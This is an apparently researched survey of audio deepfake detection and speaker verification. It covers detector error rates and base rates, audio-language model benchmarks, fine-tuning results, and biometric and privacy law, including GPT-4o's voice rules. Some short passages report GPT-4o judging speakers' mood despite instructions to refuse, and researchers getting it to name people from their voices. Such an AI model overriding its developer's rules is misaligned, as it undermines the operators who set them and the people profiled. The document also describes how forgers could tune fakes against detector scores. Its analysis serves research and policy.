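How far a detector's results can be trusted depends on the share of fakes among the recordings it checks. If a bank's fraud desk receives mostly fakes, because customers forward only calls that already seem suspicious, almost every alarm is right but about a third of the "real" results are wrong. On a platform that scans every upload, "real" results are nearly always right, but most alarms may be false and lead to honest people being accused.

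The same calculation is quicker with odds. An alarm is 19 times as likely for a fake as for a real recording (95% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of a fake by 19. Starting odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, which is again a probability of 16%. A second alarm from an independent detector of the same quality would raise the odds to 361 to 99, a probability of about 78%. But detectors trained on the same recordings are unlikely to be independent, so the second alarm may add much less.

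A user therefore needs to know both of a detector's error rates, which a single accuracy figure can hide. AntiDeepfake, a free detector from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, was right on only 70% of the Podonos clips, but nearly all its errors were missed fakes. It missed 58.6% of the fakes and flagged 0.4% of the real speech. If those rates held elsewhere, about half its alarms would be right when one recording in 100 is fake, compared with 16% for the 95% detector. A newsroom could take its alarms seriously, but it misses too many fakes for a "real" result to clear a recording for publication.

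Most users have to guess what share of recordings are fake. An editor who gets one leaked recording can't look up how many such leaks are fake, and has to judge from the source, the content and how the recording arrived. This difficulty is absent from a test set that is known to be half fake, like the one Podonos uses.

### Fakes from unfamiliar generators

The calculation also holds only if the detector's error rates stay the same outside the test. They often get much worse when fakes come from a generator that was not in the detector's training data.

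Detectors do extremely well on familiar material. *DetectZoo* (2026) tested six of them on a sample from ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and fake speech. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real recording, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. All six scored above 0.978, but the fakes came from systems built in 2018 or earlier.

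*AUDETER* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine existing detectors on newer fakes. Its collection has about three million synthetic clips from 21 speech generators, several from 2025, alongside real speech from celebrities, volunteers, the US Congress and audiobooks. The detectors' equal error rates ranged from about 24% to 60%. A rate above 50% means the detector tended to rate fakes as more genuine than real speech. If one recording in 100 were fake, even a detector with a 24% equal error rate would be right in only about 3% of its alarms.

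Retraining one detector on the new collection cut its equal error rate there from 35.8% to 0.71%. Its rate also fell from 7.46% to 1.87% on In-the-Wild, a separate collection that includes deepfakes of celebrities. Outdated training data therefore explains much of the failure, and developers can fix that part.

But on another collection, DFADD, retraining raised the detector's error rate from 7.5% to 22.8%. Wang, Huang and colleagues think that some generators leave such distinctive traces that a detector learns to rely on those instead of subtler clues that many fakes share. They tried leaving the two most distinctive generators out of training at first and adding them later, while keeping the detector close to what it had already learned. With a different detector, this gave an error rate of 6.3% on DFADD, compared with 27.7% after ordinary retraining, though it made slightly more errors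 on the new collection.

Detectors also make more errors when real speech differs from the real speech they were trained on. The researchers trained detectors on real speech from volunteers and fakes from one generator, SparkTTS. The equal error rate was 10% on other recordings from the same volunteer collection and fakes from a range of text-to-speech systems. It was 48% on congressional speech and fakes from those same systems. A detector may therefore mistake a witness's real speech for a fake more often than the published figures suggest if the witness has an unusual accent or a poor microphone.

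Free detectors seem to do no better in newer tests. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight on English and Spanish fakes from ten generators, most released or updated in 2025. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29%, and four had rates of 47% or above, about the same as guessing. None got below 41% on Seed-VC, which converts one person's speech into another's voice.

Ordinary file handling can also affect detection. Compressing the fakes as MP3 files raised the best detector's equal error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%. Adding white noise lowered it to 17.4%, but Sharma and Wang altered only the fakes, so the detector may have identified them by the noise itself. This result is therefore poor evidence that the detector works well on noisy recordings.

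The top two commercial products on the Podonos leaderboard, both from Neural Defend, classified 99.93% of clips correctly, and 13 of the 28 systems reached at least 95%. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%. At the leaders' false alarm rate of about 0.1%, roughly 91% of alarms would be correct if one recording in 100 were fake, but only about half would be correct if one in 1,000 were fake.

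There are reasons to expect worse performance in practice. Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, which ran its own products and submitted the answers for Podonos to score against private labels. Podonos also keeps the list of generators secret, so vendors can't tune a detector to exactly that list, but they may have trained on many of the same generators. The real speech comes from public collections that any vendor can train on. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips that imitate phone calls but has published no results for them, so the 99.93% is weak evidence of how well the products would work on a call like the one Molesini received.

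### How the risks compare with speaker verification

The dual-use case against deepfake detection is weaker than the case against speaker verification. Speaker verification can do its worst harm when its results are correct, as when a stalker matches two anonymous recordings or an employer identifies a source. A more accurate system would make both people more dangerous. A correct deepfake detection result, however, usually helps the person who asked and harms only someone who made a fake.

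Much of the harm from deepfake detection comes from mistakes, so better detectors reduce that harm. The exception is when forgers use a detector's results to improve their fakes, because they learn more from a good detector than from a bad one. But a good detector is also harder to fool, and fooling it does not help a forger find or track anyone.

When run on 10,000 recordings, a verification system can find a particular person, while a deepfake detector only lists suspected fakes. The list doesn't name the speakers, but it can still be unfair, since a 5% false alarm rate would put hundreds of genuine recordings on it.

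The difference between deepfake detection and speaker verification shrinks when a detector compares a suspect clip with known speech from the supposed speaker, as the method of Pianese and colleagues does. A stalker could submit an anonymous recording with a sample of a woman's voice and ask whether the recording is a fake of her. If the result is "genuine", the stalker learns that she is the speaker. A rule that allows all deepfake detection would permit this request, so the rule needs to treat requests that include a reference voice as a form of verification.

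Detection errors can still do serious damage. Labeling a genuine recording as fake could discredit a whistleblower, and accepting a fake as real could cost a bank millions. These risks are a reason to demand published error rates and careful wording of results. They are a weaker reason to ban detection, because people would still have to decide whether to believe a recording without being able to check it.

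### Free or restricted access

One argument for making detectors freely available is that banks can buy a commercial product, but most families and small newspapers that receive fakes will use whatever is free or already on their phones. That may be an audio-language model, if it doesn't refuse. Forgers can already download detectors and test fakes on them in private, as often as they like, so refusing a father who wants to check one voicemail does little to stop them.

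Free access also lets outsiders check whether detectors work. Sharma and Wang could test eight of them because the developers had published the trained models. With a closed product, the public often must rely on the vendor's own tests or on answers the vendor sends to a leaderboard.

Those who favour restrictions can point to the same results. Most of the free detectors that forgers can download perform close to chance on current fakes, so getting a fake past one proves little. Unlimited access to one of the best commercial detectors would help forgers much more, especially if it returned a precise score that showed whether each change to a fake had made it harder to detect. Since October 2026, Podonos has accepted only one submission per vendor per month and refused to score multiple versions of a detector, to make it harder for vendors to improve their results by similar trial and error.

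Restrictions could also protect users from bad detectors. A free tool that reports "94% fake" but is no better than guessing may do more harm than having no tool. A trained examiner would know to ask which recordings it was trained on and how often it flags real ones as fake.

The strongest of these arguments support limits on repeated testing and on precise scores. They don't justify withholding a single answer from someone with one suspicious recording, if the detector's error rates are low enough for the answer to be useful. Restricting the best detectors to approved professionals would also risk putting defendants at a disadvantage. If prosecutors could use one and the defence could not, a defendant whose recording the prosecution called fake would have no equally good way to challenge the result.

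## Testing whether an audio-language model can do the tasks

An answer about one suspicious recording is useful only if the model is right much more often than chance. If the father asks whether the voicemail is really from his daughter and the model guesses, a confident "yes" could persuade him to send the money. A model that can only guess should decline or say that it can't tell, even if its developer allows the request. Anyone writing or judging a rule for these requests therefore needs to know the model's error rates first.

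Error rates also help explain refusals. If a model replies that it can't compare voices and does no better than chance in tests, the reply is true, whatever caused it. If the model does well when asked the same question in another form, the refusal more likely comes from a rule against comparing voices.

A model's measured accuracy depends on how testers count replies that contain no answer. *CoLMbo-SV* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen2-Audio on 600 pairs of voices, prompting it to write a report on each pair that ended in a verdict. About 551 reports reached no verdict, and 23 of the other 49 were right. The model's accuracy is therefore 47% if testers exclude the reports without a verdict, and 4% if they count them as wrong.

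A safety rule probably didn't cause the missing verdicts. After the researchers trained the model on examples of such reports, only about 1% of its reports lacked a verdict, but the share rose to 72% when they added measurements of the two voices to the request. The measurements made the request longer and harder to follow, but no more sensitive. Testers can avoid confusing refusals, unusable replies and wrong answers by recording them separately.

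### Comparing two voices without special training

In September 2025, Ren and colleagues tested three open models, Kimi-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Step-Audio 2, on pairs of recordings from three public collections. VoxCeleb1 has celebrity interviews, CN-Celeb has Chinese celebrities in various settings, and 3D-Speaker has speech recorded on different devices, at different distances and in different dialects. Half the pairs in each test came from the same speaker, so guessing would score 50%.

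The researchers chose difficult pairs. In the age test, the same-speaker pairs came from recordings made more than ten years apart. In the gender test, each different-speaker pair had two people of the same gender, so a model couldn't get the answer by telling men from women.

They also varied how they presented the clips. In one version, they put a second of silence between the clips and asked how many people were speaking. In others, they joined the clips without a gap, supplied them as two separate files, or played one over the other. Overlaid clips gave results close to 50% almost everywhere. The version with silence usually worked best. With it, Kimi-Audio reached 70.2% on the gender test, the best result on VoxCeleb1. The best result on any collection was 74.3%, also from Kimi-Audio, on CN-Celeb clips longer than six seconds. No model got above 58% on clips shorter than two seconds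 or recorded on different devices.

These results depend heavily on the question the model is asked. Li and colleagues also joined two clips with a second of silence, but asked Kimi-Audio directly whether the speaker was the same. On Vox1-O, a standard list of VoxCeleb1 pairs, it was right only 38% of the time. Its equal error rate was 62%, so it tended to score pairs from different speakers higher than pairs from the same speaker.

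Qwen2.5-Omni had the lowest equal error rate of the three untrained models in that study, at 32.03%. Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" to every pair and had a rate of 33%, but Baali and colleagues measured 47% for it on the same list when they asked for a full report instead of one word.

An equal error rate of 32% does not show that a model recognises many voices, because a system that could only tell men from women would do about as well. Suppose half of the different-speaker pairs consist of a man and a woman. The system rejects all of those pairs and accepts two-thirds of the remaining pairs at random. It then wrongly rejects a third of the same-speaker pairs and wrongly accepts a third of the different-speaker pairs (two-thirds of the half that are the same sex), for an equal error rate of 33%.

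Qwen2.5-Omni's equal error rate rose to 44.7% on Vox1-H, a harder list with no pairs of a man and a woman, which fits this explanation. Kimi-Audio's 70.2% on same-gender pairs shows that these models can pick up more than gender, though some of that result could come from similarities between recordings rather than voices.

None of the three untrained models would be useful for finding one person among many. Li and colleagues also calculated a detection cost similar to NIST's. Even at its best threshold, each model scored 1.000, which is no better than rejecting every pair without listening.

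### Closed models

Closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, are not reliably better. When Thebaud and colleagues asked models for confidence scores, a June 2025 version of GPT-4o did best, with an equal error rate of 22.6% on Vox1-O, but its rate rose to 38.9% on Vox1-H. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was about 45% on both lists. Refusals can't explain GPT-4o's errors, because it gave a usable score for all but 0.05% of the pairs.

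In *SpeakerSleuth*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to checking a long voice message. They gave models a reference clip and five turns of speech from a conversation, and asked whether one person had spoken all five. In two-thirds of the cases, software had changed the voice in one turn. With altered and unaltered cases weighted equally, GPT-4o scored 52.0%, and the best of the twelve audio-language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 64.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly accepted 97% of the unaltered conversations but caught only 12% of the cases where the new voice resembled the old one.

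The same models did better when they could compare options. When asked which of three clips best matched a speaker, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. So part of its difficulty was deciding how different two voices must be to count as different people. Dedicated networks had this problem too. ECAPA-TDNN, the widely used verification network, picked the right clip 99% of the time but scored at most about 62% on the yes-or-no task, where it needed a fixed threshold.

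Models did worse when they were also given transcripts of what the other people in the conversation said, often missing even a switch from a man's voice to a woman's. Text that made sense seemed to outweigh the change in sound. A scammer's voicemail is also likely to make sense, so a model may be least reliable when the message contains convincing family details.

### Coarse traits and similar voices

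In *SpeakerCard-1M*, Peng, Plchot and colleagues (2026) tested how finely models can distinguish voices. They gave eight open and closed models a recording and two written descriptions, and asked which description fit the speaker. In some trials, the wrong description differed from the right one in a single trait. When that trait was gender, six of the eight models chose correctly at least 94% of the time. When it was pitch, their scores ranged from 49% to 77%.

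The researchers sorted pitch into five levels. Most models scored near 50% on pitch when the descriptions differed by one level, and 82% to 94% when they differed by three. Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 stayed near chance throughout.

In the hardest trials, the wrong description belonged to another person with the same gender, age band and accent, but a different pitch or vocal quality. The eight models scored between 49% and 55%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was the best overall at rejecting descriptions with one false trait (88%), scored 52% here. A network trained for the task scored 73%, so the descriptions contained usable information. Software produced the pitch labels and no human checked them, which may explain some of the errors.

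This test compares a voice with text, so it doesn't directly measure speaker verification. But it suggests why an audio-language model may seem convincing in a casual trial and fail when it matters. A user who tries it on his own voice and his wife's will probably get the right answer. The model is much more likely to fail to tell two sisters apart, or to tell a daughter from a clone of her voice.

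### How much fine-tuning helps with verification

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on 200,000 pairs of clips. In half of the pairs, both clips had the same speaker. They left the original model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged and trained a much smaller set of added weights so that the model would correctly answer "Yes" or "No". This ordinary method cut the equal error rate on Vox1-O from 32.03% to 7.01%.

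A single right or wrong word teaches the model little about what to listen for. Li and colleagues therefore propose TS-SP, which trains the model in two stages. The first trains the part that processes sound to recognise which of 5,994 people is speaking, which forces it to preserve differences between individuals. The second keeps that part unchanged and trains the language model to compare two clips. TS-SP achieved an equal error rate of 4.37%, but it involved more training overall, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the speaker-recognition stage.

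Dedicated systems are still much more accurate. Baali and colleagues report an equal error rate of 0.17% for ReDimNet-B6 on the same list. At each system's equal-error threshold, 10,000 different-speaker pairs would produce about 17 false matches with ReDimNet-B6, 437 with TS-SP and 3,203 with the untrained Qwen2.5-Omni.

Another approach is to give the language model a voiceprint from a dedicated network. Thebaud and colleagues connected ECAPA-TDNN to TinyLLaMA, a small text-only model, and got an equal error rate of 1.87%. When they trained the combination on only 12.4 hours of speech from 600 people, the error rate was 3.57%. The same approach gave 14.76% with a larger language model, Ministral 3, and they could not explain why. Baali and colleagues got 0.99% with their own combined system, CoLMbo-SV.

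| Model | Training for verification | Equal error rate on Vox1-O | On the harder Vox1-H | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 45.1% | 44.3% | Thebaud and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | None | 22.6% | 38.9% | Thebaud and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 32.0% | 44.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.0% | 19.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | TS-SP | 4.4% | 9.4% | Li and colleagues |
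| TinyLLaMA | Fine-tuning with added voiceprints | 1.9% | 2.2% | Thebaud and colleagues |
| CoLMbo-SV | Fine-tuning with added voiceprints | 1.0% | Not reported | Baali and colleagues |
| ReDimNet-B6 | Dedicated system | 0.2% | Not reported | Baali and colleagues |

The researchers obtained scores from the models in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little.

In the combined systems, most of the accuracy comes from the dedicated network. The one inside CoLMbo-SV has an equal error rate of 0.34% by itself, so adding the language model makes the decisions less accurate. However, the language model also writes a report on the two voices. About 82% of the numbers in these reports matched measurements of the recordings, but the reports explained the system's verdicts poorly. They mentioned 52% of the three features that most influenced the verdict on a pair, compared with 50%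 of the three that most influenced the verdict on a different, randomly chosen pair.

Fine-tuned models can also do well on difficult clips. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, it was right on 80.9% of pairs of clips shorter than two seconds, slightly ahead of ECAPA-TDNN at 78.8%. On clips longer than six seconds, Kimi-Audio scored 89.5% and ECAPA-TDNN 95.6%. The researchers drew Kimi-Audio's nine million training pairs from the same three collections as the test pairs, so these figures don't show how it would do on unfamiliar recordings.

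TS-SP did much worse on unfamiliar recordings. On CN-Celeb, which was not in its training data, its equal error rate was 16.74%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 16.49%, so TS-SP's extra stage brought no benefit there, though both improved on the untrained model's 31.93%. A developer who tested TS-SP only on VoxCeleb would have underestimated its error rate on CN-Celeb by almost three-quarters.

### How always answering "no" can score 99.49%

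A high accuracy figure can also be misleading on the CN-Celeb test. Only 1,776 of its 348,430 pairs had the same speaker. A program that ignored the audio and always answered "no" would therefore be 99.49% accurate, as Li and colleagues point out, but it would never recognise anyone.

The untrained Qwen2.5-Omni was 89.72% accurate on this list and TS-SP only 34.89%, although TS-SP had the much lower equal error rate. The accuracy on each kind of pair explains the difference:

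| System | Same-speaker pairs right | Different-speaker pairs right | Overall accuracy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0% | 100% | 99.49% | 50.0% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0% | 90.0% | 89.72% | 62.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.4% | 49.7% | 49.92% | 74.5% |
| TS-SP | 99.6% | 34.6% | 34.89% | 67.1% |

The average in the last column gives both kinds of pair equal weight, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Both fine-tuned models have a higher average than the untrained one.

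Despite the average, TS-SP's answers aren't safe to use. It answered "yes" to about 1,769 of the same-speaker pairs and about 226,850 of the different-speaker pairs, so fewer than 1% of its "yes" answers were right. Its scores still separated the two kinds of pair fairly well, and a higher threshold would have removed many of the false matches, but only an operator who can see the scores can set one.

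### Detecting fakes

Untrained audio-language models are also poor at deepfake detection. In *Investigating the Viability of Employing Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Chuchra, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2-Audio and another open model, SALMONN, on 14,710 clips from ASVspoof 2019, half of them fake. They tried two short questions and a longer one that described typical signs of synthetic speech, such as a monotonous tone or clicks. Accuracy ranged from 34% to 50%, so describing the signs did not make the models reliable.

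After both models were fine-tuned on 5,160 clips from the same collection, SALMONN reached 96% to 98%. Qwen2-Audio reached 96% in its best version, but only about 59% when its training mixed two forms of the question.

Almost none of this improvement carried over to In-the-Wild, the collection that includes celebrity deepfakes. The best fine-tuned model was right on 66% of the clips. About 63% of the clips are real, so a program that always answered "real" would have done nearly as well. Some fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-Audio scored 37%, the same as calling every clip fake. The fine-tuned models labelled most of the collection as fake. Such a model would be worse for a whistleblower with a real recording than one that hadn't been fine-tuned.

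Chuchra and colleagues also left out replies in the wrong format. *Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counted such replies as wrong, and Qwen2-Audio's accuracy was 24% on one set of fakes and 2% on another. These low scores mostly measure the model's failure to follow the format.

Chen and colleagues built their own detector from a speech network and a small language model. It takes a genuine reference clip, a suspect clip, and written measurements of features such as pitch, then generates an explanation followed by a verdict. A larger language model wrote the training explanations after being given the correct answers, so they may justify a verdict rather than show how to reach it.

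Training the detector on short explanations raised its accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 from 65% to 98.7%. On fakes from two newer speech generators, Fish-Speech and CosyVoice2, it scored 47%. Adding fakes from those generators to its training data raised this to 95%, with only a small loss on ASVspoof 2019. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the detector on six kinds of fake and tested it on thirteen others. It caught every fake of one kind but only 22% of another.

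The problem may lie partly in how audio-language models process sound. Many use Whisper, a speech network trained to produce transcripts. That training does little to preserve faint traces of synthesis that don't affect the words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DFALLM*, compared Whisper with Wav2Vec2-BERT, which was trained on unlabelled speech and preserves more of the sound. They trained both on samples from ten public collections and tested them on ASVspoof 2019, In-the-Wild and clips from the demonstration pages of speech generators.

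A small version of Whisper averaged 84.9% and Wav2Vec2-BERT averaged 95.8% when each was attached to the same small language model. The speech network accounted for most of Wav2Vec2-BERT's score, since it averaged 94.9% with a simple classifier and no language model. Replacing the small language model with one 14 times as large lowered the average to 93.9%.

So a language model adds little to a real-or-fake decision. It helped more with finding which part of a recording was fake, where the overlap between the predicted and actual fake sections rose from 54% to 74%. It was worse at identifying how a fake was made, scoring 87% against 93%.

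*DFALLM* averaged 94% on the two collections outside its training data, compared with 66% in Chuchra and colleagues' test. More varied training data and a different speech network probably both helped. But In-the-Wild dates from 2022, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would detect the output of new generators.

### Combining the tasks

Savelyeva and colleagues tested their three-way choice between the genuine speaker, a human impostor and a fake on ASVspoof 5, a harder successor to the 2019 collection. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio was right 27.7% of the time and SALMONN 43.8%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Fine-tuning on about 1.8 million pairs raised both to about 85%.

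Speaker verification and deepfake detection can interfere with each other. Adding a training objective for telling speakers apart raised SALMONN's accuracy on that task from 81% to 96%, but lowered its accuracy at detecting fakes from 96% to 21%. A second objective, for detecting fakes, recovered most of that loss. Extra training on difficult pairs brought overall accuracy to 89.3%, compared with 86.7% for the best combination of conventional systems tested.

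Training SALMONN to explain its decisions did not improve its score. On the same 90,000 training pairs, it scored 83.9% with explanations and 86.0% without. Chen and colleagues got a different result, perhaps because their detector also received measurements of the recordings, but a plausible explanation is still not a reason to trust a verdict.

### Why the probability of "yes" is not a confidence score

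The best version of SALMONN had higher accuracy than the conventional systems but a worse equal error rate, 22% against 13% or 14%. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which answer the model gives, while the equal error rate depends on how well its scores rank all the pairs.

To get a score, Savelyeva and colleagues take only the probabilities of the three permitted answers and rescale them to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 6%, "no" 3%, "fake" 1% and other words 90%. Rescaling turns the 6% into 60%, which looks like moderate confidence in a match, even though the model would probably have given none of the three answers.

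Even when nearly all the probability is on the permitted answers, an answer's probability is only how likely the model is to produce that word. Training the model to produce the right word doesn't ensure that this equals the chance that the word is correct. Savelyeva and colleagues note that the probability also depends on the prompt's format, how the model tends to follow instructions and its prior leaning towards some answers. Asking the question in Chinese instead of English had such an effect on Li and colleagues' model.

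The mix of training examples also affects the probabilities a model gives. Half of Li and colleagues' training pairs had the same speaker. As with a deepfake detector's alarms, the right probability depends on how common matches are, so a 95% probability that is right for that mix should fall to 16% if only one pair in 100 has the same speaker.

An operator with access to the scores can correct for much of this by running the model on labelled recordings from its own callers and measuring how often the model is right at each score. The correction may fail if the question, the microphones or the model changes. A father using a public chatbot has no labelled recordings and usually no scores, so he can't tell how often the model is right when it says "I'm 90% sure".

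### What this means for risk now and later

An audio-language model that hasn't been trained for speaker verification would be a poor tool for a stalker or an employer trying to identify a source. With a false match rate of 32%, a search through 200 innocent employees would wrongly match about 64 of them. Because ECAPA-TDNN is far more accurate and free to download, refusing speaker verification prevents little effective tracking today, though it protects people from false accusations and false reassurance.

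This could change quickly, because the weakness comes largely from training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their model on two graphics processors, and Thebaud and colleagues needed only one. Anyone who can download an open model can do the same, whatever its developer trained it to refuse. They would still get better results from a dedicated system, so the greater change would come if a popular voice assistant could compare voices well. Its users wouldn't need to install or understand special software.

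A developer could train a model to compare voices without intending to. An assistant that takes notes in meetings has to track who said what, and training for that rewards a model for telling voices apart. In *MSU-Bench* (2026), which asks questions about who said what in conversations, Google's closed Gemini models did better than all six open models, though the test does not measure speaker verification directly. The closed models in all these studies have newer successors, which may already be better at comparing voices. A developer whose rule relies on the model being unable to compare voices needs to repeat the test with each release.

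For deepfake detection, fine-tuning could turn a model that does no better than chance into a useful one, but the benefit may not last. Chen and colleagues' detector went from 47% to 95% on two new generators only after it had trained on their output. A developer who offers detection would have to keep adding fakes from new generators to the training data, and test the model on generators it has never encountered. Otherwise, users would get confident answers from a model whose published accuracy applied only to older fakes.

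## Deciding what a model should refuse: biometric law and developers' rules

A model that compares voices well may still have to refuse to do so, because some laws restrict who can turn a person's voice into a voiceprint. These laws mostly bind companies, so they affect the developer of an audio-language model, and any business that builds a product with it, more than the user, whether a father or a stalker.

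### Voiceprints and consent in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 leads to hundreds of lawsuits a year, as He and colleagues note. It puts voiceprints in the same category as fingerprints and face scans. Before a private company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release, which can be electronic. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it can't sell the data.

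Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, anyone whose voiceprint a company collects without a release can sue. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they don't need to show further harm. The Act sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since an amendment in August 2024, a person can claim only once for repeated collection by the same method. A company that negligently took voiceprints from 100,000 people in Illinois could still owe them $100 million.

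BIPA doesn't define a voiceprint, but courts have distinguished it from an ordinary recording. In 2022 a federal court in Illinois allowed a claim over McDonald's automated drive-through assistant to proceed because the customer alleged that the software analysed features of his voice as well as taking his order.

More recently, in December 2025, an Illinois woman sued Fireflies.AI, whose software joins online meetings and takes notes. She alleges that somebody else switched it on in a meeting she attended, and that it made a voiceprint of her without her consent in order to label who said what. If she is right, a company can't rely on the account holder's consent alone, because the software also processes everyone else's voice.

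Whether an audio-language model makes voiceprints under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) is an open question. He et al. got GPT-4o to name public figures from their voices, and they argue that such a model may store voiceprint information. They compare this to lawsuits alleging that face recognition models store "face geometry". A developer could reply that the encoder's vectors exist only while the model handles a request, and that nobody uses them to look people up. It could also cite *Zellmer v. Meta*, a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court held that Facebook's numerical descriptions of non-users' faces fell outside BIPA because they couldn't identify anyone.

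That defence gets weaker as models get better at telling speakers apart. The developer of a model that often confuses speakers can plausibly say that its vectors don't identify people. Li and colleagues trained their model to recognise individual speakers, so that claim would be much harder to make about a model like theirs.

BIPA also exempts banks covered by the main federal law on financial privacy, as well as state and local agencies and their contractors. It therefore leaves out most bank logins and many prison voiceprint databases, even though prisoners have little choice about enrolling. Because of these gaps, developers can't rely on the law to identify which uses do the most harm.

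California's privacy law defines biometric information more broadly. As He and colleagues point out, it covers voice recordings from which someone could extract a voiceprint. But the recordings count as biometric only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, to establish someone's identity.

### When European law treats a voice as sensitive

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any recording of an identifiable person, so a company needs a lawful reason even to store a voicemail. Article 9 also forbids companies from processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception applies. For a voice login, the usual exception is the customer's explicit consent.

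The same recording can therefore become sensitive when a company uses it for a new purpose. A call centre that keeps calls to train its staff doesn't need explicit consent under the biometric rule. If it later makes voiceprints from those calls to recognise customers, it needs explicit consent or another exception. The GDPR's definition of biometric data includes data that "allow or confirm" a person's identification, so it covers checking a speaker against one voiceprint as well as searching among many.

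In 2019, Britain's privacy regulator enforced these rules by ordering the tax department, HMRC, to delete about five million voiceprints. HMRC had enrolled millions of callers in a voice login without giving them a proper chance to refuse.

Article 9 also protects data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, so attribute inference can break the law even if nobody makes a voiceprint. A company that uses a model to infer illness from a customer's voice is handling health data. In the United States, He and colleagues see a similar risk under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. An employer may break it if a hiring model detects a candidate's sex or race from the voice and that affects the result.

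The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so Article 9 doesn't restrict the father when he checks his voicemail. The exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the model for him. A stalker may also be exempt, in which case the victim has to rely on criminal law.

### How the EU AI Act separates verification from identification

Speaker verification and speaker identification both count as biometric processing under the GDPR, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 treats them differently. The Act defines biometric verification as a one-to-one check of a person's identity against data they provided earlier. Biometric identification means finding out who someone is by comparing them with a database of people, and the Act calls it remote if the person takes no active part. The Act's preamble lists the voice among the features such systems can use.

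The EU AI Act classes remote identification systems as high-risk, so their developers must test them, document them and allow for human oversight, among other duties. A verification system is not high-risk if its only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The Act bans police from using real-time remote identification in public places, with a few exceptions such as searching for a kidnap victim.

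A bank login is clearly verification. Checking callers against a watchlist of known fraudsters looks like remote identification, because the callers may not know about the comparison. But comparing a stalker's two anonymous clips fits neither definition well, since there is no claimed identity to confirm and no database to search.

The high-risk category also depends on what a developer intends a system to do. A general-purpose assistant doesn't become a speaker identification system because it can sometimes identify a speaker. If a security company built a voice search on the same model, that company would take on the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Developers therefore have a legal reason to publish a rule against identifying speakers, even if the model doesn't always follow it, because the rule helps to show that they didn't intend this use.

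The EU AI Act bans some practices for any company, whatever it calls its product. Companies may not use biometric data to sort people by race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. They also may not infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. He et al. doubt that developers can reliably enforce the emotion ban, because GPT-4o often judged a speaker's mood from the audio even when instructed to refuse.

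These bans took effect in February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for biometric systems. A company planning a voice product therefore needs to check which date is in force.

### Whether these laws restrict deepfake detection

None of these laws restricts deepfake detection as such. A detector that works from one recording doesn't need to establish whose voice it is, so Europe's stricter rule on biometric identification shouldn't apply, though a company still needs a lawful reason to process the recording if someone could identify the speaker. A detector that compares the clip with genuine speech from the supposed speaker, as Pianese and colleagues' method does, requires a voiceprint, so the company may need a signed release in Illinois and explicit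 consent in the EU.

The first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, listed police tools for detecting deepfakes as high-risk. The final version dropped that entry but kept one for tools that help police judge the reliability of evidence, which would probably include a detector that police use on a disputed recording. Police can still use such a tool if it meets the requirements on testing and oversight.

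Article 50 of the Act is meant to make fakes easier to detect. It requires companies whose systems generate audio to mark it so that software can recognise it as artificial. This duty was also due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. A developer would therefore have trouble citing these laws to justify refusing to check a single clip for signs of synthesis.

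### What OpenAI told GPT-4o to refuse

Developers can go further than the law requires. OpenAI set out detailed rules for GPT-4o in August 2024:

| What the user asks | Rule | OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking, judging by the voice | Refuse | A celebrity saying a random sentence |
| Who is speaking, when the words explicitly identify the speaker | Answer | None given |
| Who said a famous line | Answer | "Four score and seven years ago", from Abraham Lincoln |
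| A trait that the audio can't reveal | Refuse | How intelligent the speaker is |
| A trait that the audio might reveal | Answer with a hedge | "they sound like they have a British accent" |

Whether GPT-4o may give a name depends on how it gets the name. If a woman in a recording says "I'm Anna Schmidt", the model can repeat her name. If it could identify her only by her voice, it should refuse. In the Lincoln example, the speaker is a random member of the public, so the model only has to recognise the quotation.

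It is often hard to tell from a transcript whether the model followed this rule. If GPT-4o replies "That's Barack Obama", it may have recognised the voice or inferred the name from a remark about his time in the White House. He et al. dealt with this by first removing every clip whose speaker GPT-4o could name from the clip's transcript alone.

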